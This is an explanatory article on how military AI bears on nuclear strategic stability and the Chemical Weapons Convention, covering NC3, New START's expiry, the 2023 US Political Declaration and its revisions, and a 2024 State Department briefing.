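# Military AI and arms control: why AI is presented as a threat to nuclear stability and the chemical weapons ban

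## Nuclear stability, the chemical weapons ban and military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort satellite images, merge sensor reports, plan routes and suggest courses of action. Most of these uses have little to do with nuclear or chemical weapons, but US officials, other governments and some researchers argue that military AI could destabilize nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. They also argue that AI could weaken the worldwide ban on chemical weapons, and that states should therefore agree on norms for military AI to supplement existing treaties.

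Concerns about AI and nuclear stability involve software in and around weapons that nine states already have. For the chemical weapons ban, the concern is mostly that research software might help someone make a banned weapon. The two problems fall under different treaties.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to enlarge its arsenal. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses a similar definition. It divides strategic stability into crisis stability, which concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, which concerns the pressure to build more or different weapons in peacetime.

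South Asia offers examples of threats to both crisis stability and arms-race stability. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles into Pakistan and aimed one strike at an air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Crisis stability fails when a government has a reason to fire now because it fears the next missile will destroy its ability to retaliate. Arms-race stability can fail without a crisis. Pakistan has worked on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads, and Su and colleagues report that this was partly to counter Indian missile defences that incorporate AI.

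Nuclear stability depends heavily on whether a state has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. The standard example is a missile submarine on patrol. An attacker that could not find the submarine could destroy every silo and airfield and still face the missiles at sea. A first strike would therefore gain nothing, and the submarine's owner would not need to rush to launch. Missiles on trucks serve the same purpose on land, but less reliably.

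A state that comes to doubt its second-strike force can dig more silos, make more of its missiles mobile, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy warheads land. The United States keeps this option for its land-based missiles, though its officials prefer the term "launch under attack", and it has claimed that China may be moving toward the same policy. Under launch on warning, a sensor error could lead a state to fire its missiles when no attack is under way.

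Those sensors belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors and links that warn of attack, inform a leader and carry launch orders. For example, NC3 includes the satellite that detects the heat of a rocket engine, the ground station that passes the signal to a command centre, the officer who briefs the head of state, and the links that carry any order back to missile crews and must still work under attack.

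Governments define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. According to Su and colleagues, Chinese usage refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems, while the US definition covers a whole infrastructure, from situational awareness to force management. Two governments could therefore promise to keep AI out of "NC3" and mean different equipment.

### What the nuclear treaties require

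The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which diplomats call the P5: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify that its civil nuclear material stays in civil use. In return, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI obliges all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament, but it sets no numerical targets or deadline. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

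The NPT therefore puts no ceiling on the arsenals of the five. Ceilings came from a line of treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the last of these was New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It allowed each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers, with each bomber counting as one warhead;
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not.

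The two governments checked each other's compliance by keeping a database of the numbers, types and locations of the items the treaty limited, notifying each other of changes, and sending inspectors to confirm the entries, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Inspectors could make 18 visits a year. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and halted the inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, so the checks stopped three years before the limits ended.

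New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the central limits informally for another year and that Washington never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. This is a policy that either side can drop, and no legally binding limit on either country's strategic forces remains. The United States had complained that New START left too many weapons uncounted. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, wanted a future agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including shorter-range ones, and to address the growth of China's arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador replied that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage".

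According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement professed a commitment to strategic stability but set out no steps towards limits. Daryl Kimball was unimpressed, pointing out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the P5 have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, and that negotiations on a successor to New START had still not begun.

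### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) goes much further than the NPT. It bans every party from developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the convention and verifies compliance.

Its drafters had to deal with the fact that industry needs a great many poisonous substances. Their answer was the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, in the text that the OPCW publishes, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same goes for precursors, the ingredients from which people make toxic chemicals. The permitted purposes are:

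- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine, but a soldier who loads the same chlorine into a bomb has made a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the convention's lists. Quantity also matters. A laboratory may keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not a warehouse full of it. The convention's definition of toxic chemicals covers all those that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm through their chemical action on living processes, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". It therefore includes molecules designed by a computer as well as those designed by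 a chemist.

Compliance with a rule about purpose is hard to verify because inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the convention also has three schedules, which list chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states developed as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A state may keep no more than one tonne of these in all, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some commercial use but could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. For example, thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes but can also be used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

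Checks on compliance start with members' declarations. *Information About the Convention*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, explains that a new member must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities to the OPCW within 30 days. Every year after that, members declare plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts and larger plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. Inspectors visit declared sites, compare what they find with the declaration, and may take samples. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, and the OPCW also investigates reports of chemical weapons use.

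A chemical weapon can be used before the convention's schedules list it. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Soviet-era Novichok family, which no schedule listed. The attack still breached the convention because the attackers intended the chemical as a weapon. In 2019, the members voted to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and that schedule's special reporting and inspection rules began to apply to them when the change took effect in June 2020.

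### Treaties, norms and confidence-building measures

New START and the CWC are treaties, which bind the states that ratify them under international law. A norm is a shared expectation about how states behave. Governments often write norms down, as the United States did in its non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of February 2023, but a state that departs from the text risks only criticism and distrust. One norm is that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed in 1985, the P5 affirmed in January 2022, and the three presidents repeated in Shenzhen.

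A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. Familiar examples are hotlines and advance notice of missile tests, and a recent one is the US–China channel for AI incidents, which Washington announced in September 2026. Treaties can make such steps mandatory, as New START did by obliging its parties to exchange notifications. For AI, a state can join a norm or a hotline without giving up any weapon or program, which makes both easier to agree to and easier to abandon.

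### The kinds of AI at issue

"Military AI" covers tools that fail in different ways. An image or signal classifier assigns a label to a picture or sensor reading, such as "launcher" or "lorry", or "missile plume" or "sunlight on cloud". Its designers set a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold means the classifier misses fewer real attacks (false negatives) but raises more false alarms (false positives), and raising it has the opposite effect. Better data and models reduce both kinds of error, but designers still have to choose a threshold.

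At a later stage, a decision-support tool gathers reports, assembles a picture of the situation and offers a commander options, sometimes in ranked order. A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to make the decision rather than merely supervise a machine that makes it, but the rule does not determine how much the person relies on the machine. The person may still be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Su and colleagues raise the concern that operators may in time mistake a system's suggestion for their own judgement.

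Language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. An armed force might build one into a decision-support tool. The model would have little historical evidence on nuclear matters to draw on, because there have been few nuclear crises and only one war in which anyone used nuclear weapons. It can also be hard to tell how a language model reached its answer.

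Molecule generators learn from databases of known compounds and propose new structures with properties that a chemist asks for, such as binding to a particular protein. Related programs predict whether a compound will be toxic. Others do retrosynthesis, working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients and a series of reactions that would produce it. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, describes all of these as increasingly common in research and industry. They are mostly civilian tools, and the phrase "military AI" fits them badly. A generator also only proposes a structure, and somebody still has to make the molecule.

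### The nuclear argument

The argument about nuclear weapons has four premises.

- **N1.** Militaries are adding AI to nuclear warning, command and surveillance.
- **N2.** In a crisis, this shortens the time for decisions or adds errors to them.
- **N3.** It may expose second-strike forces to attack.
- **N4.** Treaties that count and inspect objects do not reach software.

The conclusion is that AI can undermine strategic stability in ways that existing treaties do not prevent, and that states should therefore agree on norms for its military use.

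None of this requires a machine that launches missiles on its own. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that public discussion tends to start with such machines, and that governments have found them relatively easy to disavow, though without formal commitments. N1 concerns more limited uses, which Su and colleagues group under strategic warning, targeting and decision support. They also write that numerous nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, so N1 can be true of exploration even if operational use remains unproven.

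N2 contains two claims, and either would be enough. The claim about errors covers false alarms, missed attacks, and training data that an enemy has corrupted. The claim about time is harder to assess. A system that detects a missile launch sooner could give a leader more time to think, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. It could also leave less time if rivals with their own fast systems come to expect a response at machine speed. The outcome depends on what governments do with the time they save.

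N3 is a separate threat to nuclear stability, and it would hold even if every warning system worked perfectly. If AI helps one side find the other's submarines or mobile launchers, the other side may no longer be sure it could retaliate. It might then be tempted to fire early in a crisis or to build more weapons in peacetime. The fear that its forces could be found can have these effects before the capability exists. Evidence about what sensors can do is therefore relevant to N3, as is evidence about what governments believe sensors can do, and the two may differ.

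Premise N4 concerns the remedy. An inspector who counts the missiles at a base can't detect a software update that way. New START, which limited missiles and provided for inspections, expired in February 2026, so the premise now concerns what a successor built on the same pattern would cover. Perry World House doubts that governments can adapt this model to three nuclear peers. It suggests that cooperation on AI might progress where traditional arms control has stalled.

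### The chemical argument

The argument about chemical weapons also has four steps, of which the last follows from the others.

- **C1.** AI eases the design of toxic chemicals.
- **C2.** The new chemicals fall outside the schedules.
- **C3.** Inspectors watch materials and plants, not models.
- **C4.** The ban therefore weakens.

C1 is about design, but a weapon also requires someone to obtain the ingredients, make the substance safely, produce enough of it, keep it stable and spread it. Retrosynthesis programs and automated laboratories might help with some of that work, which would make C1 a larger claim than it first appears. A state with a chemical industry and trained weapons chemists has less to gain from a molecule generator than a small group without either.

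Under the general purpose criterion, a new poison made as a weapon is illegal whether or not the schedules list it. An unlisted poison escapes the declarations and inspections that come with listing, so C2 is a premise about detection. C3 adds that design work may leave nothing at a factory for an inspector to find. The OPCW's advisers state in their report that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

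The word "weakens" in C4 could mean that the prohibition covers less than before, that cheating becomes easier to hide, that more people become able to cheat, or that members lose confidence that the others comply. Evidence for one of these does not establish the rest.

### Which premises each case tests

Of the nine cases relevant to the two arguments, some provide evidence about machines, and others show only what governments have been willing to endorse.

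| Case | Premises | Point at issue |
|---|---|---|
| US declaration on military AI, 2023 | N1, N4 | How far a non-binding norm covers what treaties leave out |
| US briefing on AI, chemical and nuclear arms control, May 2024 | All eight, as claims | Whether officials asserted a causal link or listed the subjects together |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | N2 | How a machine's error travels towards a launch decision, and what stops it |
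| Language models in simulated nuclear crises | N2 | Whether the models' choices lean towards escalation |
| AI in the search for submarines and mobile launchers | N1, N3 | Whether hidden forces are becoming easier to find |
| Drug-design model that proposed nerve agents | C1, C2 | How easily a generator yields toxic designs, and how many are unlisted |
| OPCW study of AI, 2024 to 2026 | C1 to C4 | What the convention's own experts regard as a danger |
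| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, and the 2026 NPT conference | N1, N4 | Whether states will accept rules for software in nuclear forces |
| US–China statements, 2024 to 2026 | N2, N4 | What a promise of human control commits either side to |

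## The US declaration on military AI of 2023

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a short, non-binding text that the US State Department launched in February 2023 and revised that November. The revised version omits the original's sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

### The pledge of human control

The idea that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons is older than the declaration. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress created, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In June 2022 the British government promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used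 AI.

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper submitted to that year's NPT review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The declaration later used this wording. The promise goes further than the commission's formula, which covered only authorising an attack, because it also covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader beforehand ("informing") and what happens after the order ("executing"). The three governments described the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", and their paper never mentions AI.

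The United States repeated the pledge in October 2022, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, but replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop". The sentence ends a passage that deals with accidental and unauthorised launch and doesn't mention AI either. The department argues there that its sensors would detect and characterise an attack with high confidence, and that in the most plausible scenarios the president would have time to deliberate. It adds that the United States can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so.

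The Pentagon had defined "in the loop" for weapons in 2012 to mean that a human operator must select the targets and authorise the attack. That definition is hard to apply to "informing", since an officer who assesses a warning isn't selecting a target.

### From twelve guidelines to ten measures

Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, unveiled the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Most of its twelve guidelines adapted existing Pentagon and NATO principles. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, called the nuclear sentence the "one significant innovation". The sentence used the words of the 2022 working paper but changed "we will" to "States should". With that change, the United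 States proposed the three governments' description of their own conduct as a standard for all states.

No state had publicly endorsed the declaration when the journal's article went to press that autumn. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements, but the endorsed text no longer contained the nuclear sentence. Later that month, in remarks that Breaking Defense quoted, Jenkins explained that many governments had welcomed the sentence, but consultations had shown that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". The State Department removed the sentence so that it "did not become a stumbling block" to endorsement. In the quoted remarks she did not name the governments that had objected or give their reasons. The American, British and French pledge remained those countries' own policy, but states could now endorse the declaration without agreeing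 to it.

The State Department made other changes between the February version and the final text. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, from Inside Unmanned Systems, lists the twelve February guidelines, and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has a copy of the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). The February version said personnel should exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The final version still calls for appropriate care but omits the reference to human judgment. It also drops a request that states consider the declaration's practices when they export military AI. The February version treated the ability to switch off a misbehaving system as a design requirement, while the final version gives it as one example of a suitable safeguard. The revision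 also added a reference to automation bias and a request that states consider how AI could help protect civilians.

Under the ten measures in the final version, states should:

- make sure their armed forces adopt and implement the declaration's principles;
- use legal reviews or similar steps to keep military AI within international law;
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications;
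- take active steps to minimise unintended bias;
- make sure that the relevant personnel exercise appropriate care;
- develop systems with methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can understand and audit;
- train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to guard against automation bias;
- give each system explicit, well-defined uses;
- test safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life, and monitor systems that continue to learn;
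- put safeguards in place against failure, such as a means of detecting unintended behaviour and deactivating the system.

Endorsing states also undertake to announce their commitment, release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it, and continue discussions with one another.

None of the measures mentions nuclear or chemical weapons, but they are broad enough to apply to software in nuclear forces. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) is the most detailed commentary on the text. Both worked at the Pentagon, Steene helped develop the declaration, and they wrote the commentary partly to promote the declaration. They say "military AI capabilities" includes decision-support tools, programs that fuse intelligence data, and payroll software. They also quote a US fact sheet according to which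 the norms apply "across military domains, regardless of a system's functionality or scope of potential effects". That would include NC3. Premise N4 of the nuclear argument is that treaties that count and inspect objects do not cover software. The declaration does cover it, but Steene and Jenks explain that the measure on auditing concerns a state's own defence personnel and gives outsiders no right to inspect anything. A rival government would therefore have to take compliance on trust.

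The same fact sheet makes the declaration harder to cite as evidence that AI threatens nuclear stability. In it, the US government argued that AI would give decision-makers better information faster, which "could help avoid unintended escalation". It also warned of unpredictable consequences if states used AI carelessly. These arguments support using AI with care, and the one about faster information conflicts with premise N2, which holds that AI shortens decisions in a crisis or adds errors to them.

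### Who endorsed it

By mid-November 2023, soon after the revised text was released, 45 countries had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Hungary, Libya and Turkey. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Pentagon news report of 22 November, put the total at 47. By March 2024, when the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting of endorsing states, the total had reached 54, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The meeting drew 161 participants from 60 countries and planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

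China did not join the declaration. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that Beijing was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set standards for AI, especially military AI. He said China often resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it regards responsibility as a politically charged concept with no objective definition. The declaration therefore does not include the rival with which Washington has most reason to worry about nuclear escalation.

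### The US at later summits

The REAIM summits have produced documents separate from the declaration. At The Hague in 2023, 57 government representatives agreed on a "call to action". According to the American Journal of International Law, these included representatives of the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited.

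At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States and roughly 60 other countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", this time without China. The blueprint restored the nuclear sentence, calling it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement and repeating the 2022 formula, including "informing and executing". Britain, France and Pakistan were among those that endorsed it. Less than a year earlier, the State Department had feared that this sentence would put governments off. Some may have changed their minds after further discussion, or the department may have overestimated the resistance. The United States was also promoting the pledge elsewhere. Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons* reported that in May 2024 a US official called it an "extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" that would be welcome among the P5.

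The United States stopped supporting the summits' texts at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a commitment to 20 principles, but the United States and China declined, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Much of the document therefore resembled the declaration the United States had asked other countries to endorse in 2023. The 2026 document also called on states to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security".

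Reuters gave no official American explanation. Delegates told the agency that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries carry on. The United States did not withdraw from its own declaration by declining to sign in A Coruña, but its decision shows how easily a government can step back from a voluntary process it once led.

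### What US law adds

Congress addressed the subject in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024 (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section begins with a non-binding "sense of Congress" that AI could make early warning networks and strategic communications more secure and planning more efficient, so long as it does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

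In the statement of policy that follows, Congress said that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute the president's decisions on nuclear use. Under that principle, a person must act deliberately for the order to go ahead. The section contains no penalty or reporting requirement. It no longer includes the word "informing", so it does not cover how the president reaches a decision.

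Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, presents it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that the final authorisation of nuclear use stays "firmly under human control", while allowing AI in early warning. The statute does allow AI in early warning, but Encode's claim about human control is stronger than Congress's words, which state that AI "should not" compromise a principle about execution rather than authorisation. The Arms Control Association's overview, last reviewed in July 2026, cites section 1638 as Congress's endorsement of human control and names no later act.

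The promise about "informing" therefore rests on executive policy, which a president can change without Congress. The Trump administration repeated the promise in its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, so it has lasted through one change of administration.

| Date | Text | What it calls for in nuclear decisions | Is "informing" included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | US, British and French working paper | Human control and involvement | Yes |
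| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" | Yes |
| February 2023 | Political Declaration, first version | Human control and involvement | Yes |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration, final version | Nothing specific to nuclear weapons | No |
| September 2024 | Seoul Blueprint for Action | Human control and involvement | Yes |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 | "Positive human actions" in execution | No |
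| May 2026 | US report to the NPT conference | A human "in the loop" | Yes |

### Testing the nuclear sentence on two systems

A program that fuses warning data might combine heat detections from satellites with radar tracks, discard whatever it classifies as noise, and give officers an estimate of how many missiles are coming and from where. A president deciding whether to retaliate would depend on that estimate, so producing it looks like an action "critical to informing" the decision. The Nuclear Posture Review supports this reading, because it places the Pentagon's version of the pledge just after its assurances about sensors and warning time.

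It is much less clear what the sentence requires of such a program. No officer could approve every sensor reading that the software keeps or discards, so human control has to come later. One officer might compare the program's estimate with separate satellite and radar reports before briefing the president, while another might just read the estimate off a screen. A government could claim "human control and involvement" in both cases, though only the first officer has much chance of catching a mistake.

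In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for a meeting of the scientists' organisation Pugwash, Lin (2025) asks, "What if POTUS is being informed only by screens driven by GPT?" Lin takes "in the loop" to cover the launch decision, and asks whether it also covers the assessment of early warning information and targeting recommendations. He argues that even the full American wording does not ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard he takes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The State Department had removed that phrase from the declaration in November 2023.

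Now suppose that a second program ranks strike options for the president by expected damage, civilian deaths and the risk of further escalation. The ranking informs the president's decision, so the sentence covers this program too. A government could cite the president's final choice as proof of human control, but the president may never look at an option ranked ninth and will not see one that the program left out. Someone also had to decide how much weight to give civilian deaths against military gain. If the software doesn't show that judgement, the president may accept it unknowingly.

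The value of a human check depends partly on how much time people have to make it. At a workshop on AI and NC3 described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025), presenters worried more about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about those people could validate without time pressure. Planners could spend months examining a ranking they had prepared in peacetime, but not one that software generated after a launch warning. The warning program itself would also have to work within minutes. The attendees knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to put more AI into NC3.

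"Informing" thus covers both programs, but a state could technically meet the pledge with very little human judgement in either. In section 1638, Congress encourages the use of AI in early warning and planning, and requires human action only after the president has decided. If Steene and Jenks are right about the scope of the final declaration, both programs count as military AI, so endorsing states should test them thoroughly, have senior officials oversee them, and train their users to resist automation bias. Those steps might do more to catch a faulty warning than a promise of human involvement would, but endorsing states have not promised that a person will check the warning.

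*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a nuclear launch. This is the same narrower promise, and neither of these programs would break it.

### Inadequate, or a practical start?

The Arms Control Association objected on the day of the launch, while the nuclear sentence was still in the text. In its *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare called the principles commendable but pointed out that they were not formal rules and that nobody could readily enforce them, so any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". His colleague Shannon Bugos traced the American plan to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons,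 a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Many states in those talks wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons that can kill people, but the United States and other advanced militaries had resisted negotiating one. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the declaration an attempt to "radically undermine" the effort to reach a treaty.

These critics were mainly concerned with autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and the campaign for a treaty was not about NC3. Klare's point about enforcement applies equally to software in nuclear forces, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover programs that warn of an attack or rank strike options.

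US officials have defended the voluntary approach in scattered remarks. The State Department said it aimed to "build international consensus", and Jenkins said the nuclear sentence was dropped so that more states could endorse the rest. A senior official spoke of "building practical capacity" among the endorsers, according to The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. Together these remarks amount to an argument that broad voluntary rules can win wide support and that armed forces can start applying them at once. A treaty would take longer. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons operate by consensus, which gives every participant a veto, and Breaking Defense described them in 2023 as deadlocked for a decade. It also noted that a US president arguably cannot accept binding limits of this kind without Congress.

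The United States has a good case that its declaration has broad support, having gathered 54 endorsements in little more than a year. To win that support, it gave up the only sentence about nuclear weapons, but China still did not endorse the declaration. It is much harder to establish whether armed forces have applied the measures, because each government decides what information about its own compliance is "appropriate" to release.

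Making the rules binding would not solve that problem by itself. New START was binding, and Russia suspended its participation in the same month that the United States launched the declaration. But the United States knew what it had lost because the data exchanges and notifications stopped. If an endorsing state quietly stopped testing its warning software, or let officers pass on the output without checking it, the other endorsers would probably not find out.

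## A US briefing that joined AI, chemical and nuclear arms control, May 2024

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior official in the US State Department's arms control bureau, held an online briefing for journalists in Asia and the Pacific. The moderator announced three subjects: responsible military use of AI, concerns about compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and transparency and risk reduction among nuclear-armed states. Dean had recently discussed all three on a trip to Singapore and Vietnam, according to the transcript, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (U.S. State Department, 2024). He presented them as parts of one agenda but did not say that AI endangers the ban on chemical weapons.

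### Setting rules while the technology is new

Dean opened his case for AI norms by arguing that armed forces were only beginning to adopt AI, so governments could still settle what responsible use would look like. Such opportunities "don't come around all that often", he said. He presented the Political Declaration as the way to do this, and described its measures as "meta rules" that apply to any military use of AI, from logistics to decision-making.

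Jenkins had already written in the 2023 essay *Revitalizing Arms Control* that governments that agree on rules too soon may commit themselves to an approach that fits the technology badly, while those that wait may lose the chance to influence how armed forces use it. A voluntary text reduces the danger of committing too soon because its sponsors can easily rewrite it, as the State Department did with the declaration within nine months.

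Dean was most specific about the purposes for which armed forces use AI. A journalist asked how AI might help countries in the region monitor their seas. Dean expected it to matter a great deal, but he did not want armed forces to buy an application and use it for something its designers had not intended. He saw "a real risk of mistake and misinterpretation" in that. Mallory Stewart, the head of his bureau, had given a similar warning a month earlier in an interview with Kimball and Giacomo (2024), *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*. Her example was a military that designs an AI system for one use and then moves it unchanged to another setting.

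Suppose a coastguard trains a program to tell fishing boats from cargo ships, and the navy then uses it in a crisis to look for warships. The program has no category for warships, so it may label a destroyer as a cargo ship, and an officer who has learned to trust it on fishing boats may not check the label. Dean proposed using each application only for its intended job and training its users, including in how to resist automation bias.

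This supports part of premise N2, that AI adds errors to decisions in a crisis, but Dean was talking about surveillance at sea and did not extend the point to nuclear warning. His rule would help there only partly. A program that detects missile attacks may do the job its designers intended and still fail, because nobody can test it on a real nuclear attack. Dean expected AI to improve decisions and to help armed forces comply with the laws of war. He worried about careless use, and did not argue that AI is destabilising in itself.

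### A willing partner for nuclear arms control

The United States could start writing AI norms without its rivals, but Dean said that on nuclear stability "we need a willing partner". In his account, stability comes from open channels of communication, clear doctrine and limits that both sides accept, and no country can supply these alone. According to *Paul Dean*, a short biography from Sandia National Laboratories, he was also the US commissioner on the joint body that handled compliance with New START, a treaty Russia had stopped implementing. He wanted a "good-faith interlocutor" in Beijing as well.

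A reporter asked about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Australia was considering signing. Dean replied that there were "no shortcuts" to disarmament, and that people frustrated by the slow pace should direct their frustration at those who were really holding it up.

Stewart's interview supports his complaint about Russia. In September 2023 the United States sent Russia a diplomatic note suggesting arrangements to follow New START. Russia rejected the proposal three months later, citing US support for Ukraine.

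China was unwilling to follow the American agenda, but whether it was unwilling to talk is more debatable. Stewart met her Chinese counterpart in November 2023, and US proposals included notifying each other of missile tests, as China and Russia already do. China had not taken up the idea. In February 2024, however, it proposed a no-first-use agreement, under which each side would promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The interviewers asked Stewart whether this was a sign that Beijing wanted to reduce risks in its own way. She was willing to discuss the proposal, but could not see how such a promise fitted with China's nuclear build-up and its apparent move towards launch on warning.

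Colin Clark of Breaking Defense asked whether the United States, in its talks with China, might want a separate approach to human decision-making for cyberattacks, because they happen so fast. Dean answered about nuclear weapons instead. He said the United States would never leave a decision to use them to AI. It had made that commitment publicly with Britain and France, he said, and a similar statement by China and Russia would be very welcome among the P5. The Japan Times led its report of the briefing with this appeal to China and Russia.

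Dean's version was narrower than the 2022 pledge it was based on. He promised only that a person would make the decision, and left out the steps of informing a leader and carrying out the order. China and Russia could have made the same promise while letting software assess a missile warning and rank the possible responses. A Kyodo News reporter had asked whether there was any prospect of controlling AI in nuclear command and control, and Dean had replied with a general account of the declaration.

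### No link between AI and the chemical ban

Dean mentioned chemical weapons in only one sentence of his opening remarks, saying he wanted to strengthen the ban and support the OPCW "in the face of some growing threats", which he did not identify. None of the six questions that followed was about chemical weapons, and he mentioned only AI and nuclear stability in his closing remarks. He made none of the claims in the chemical argument (C1 to C4).

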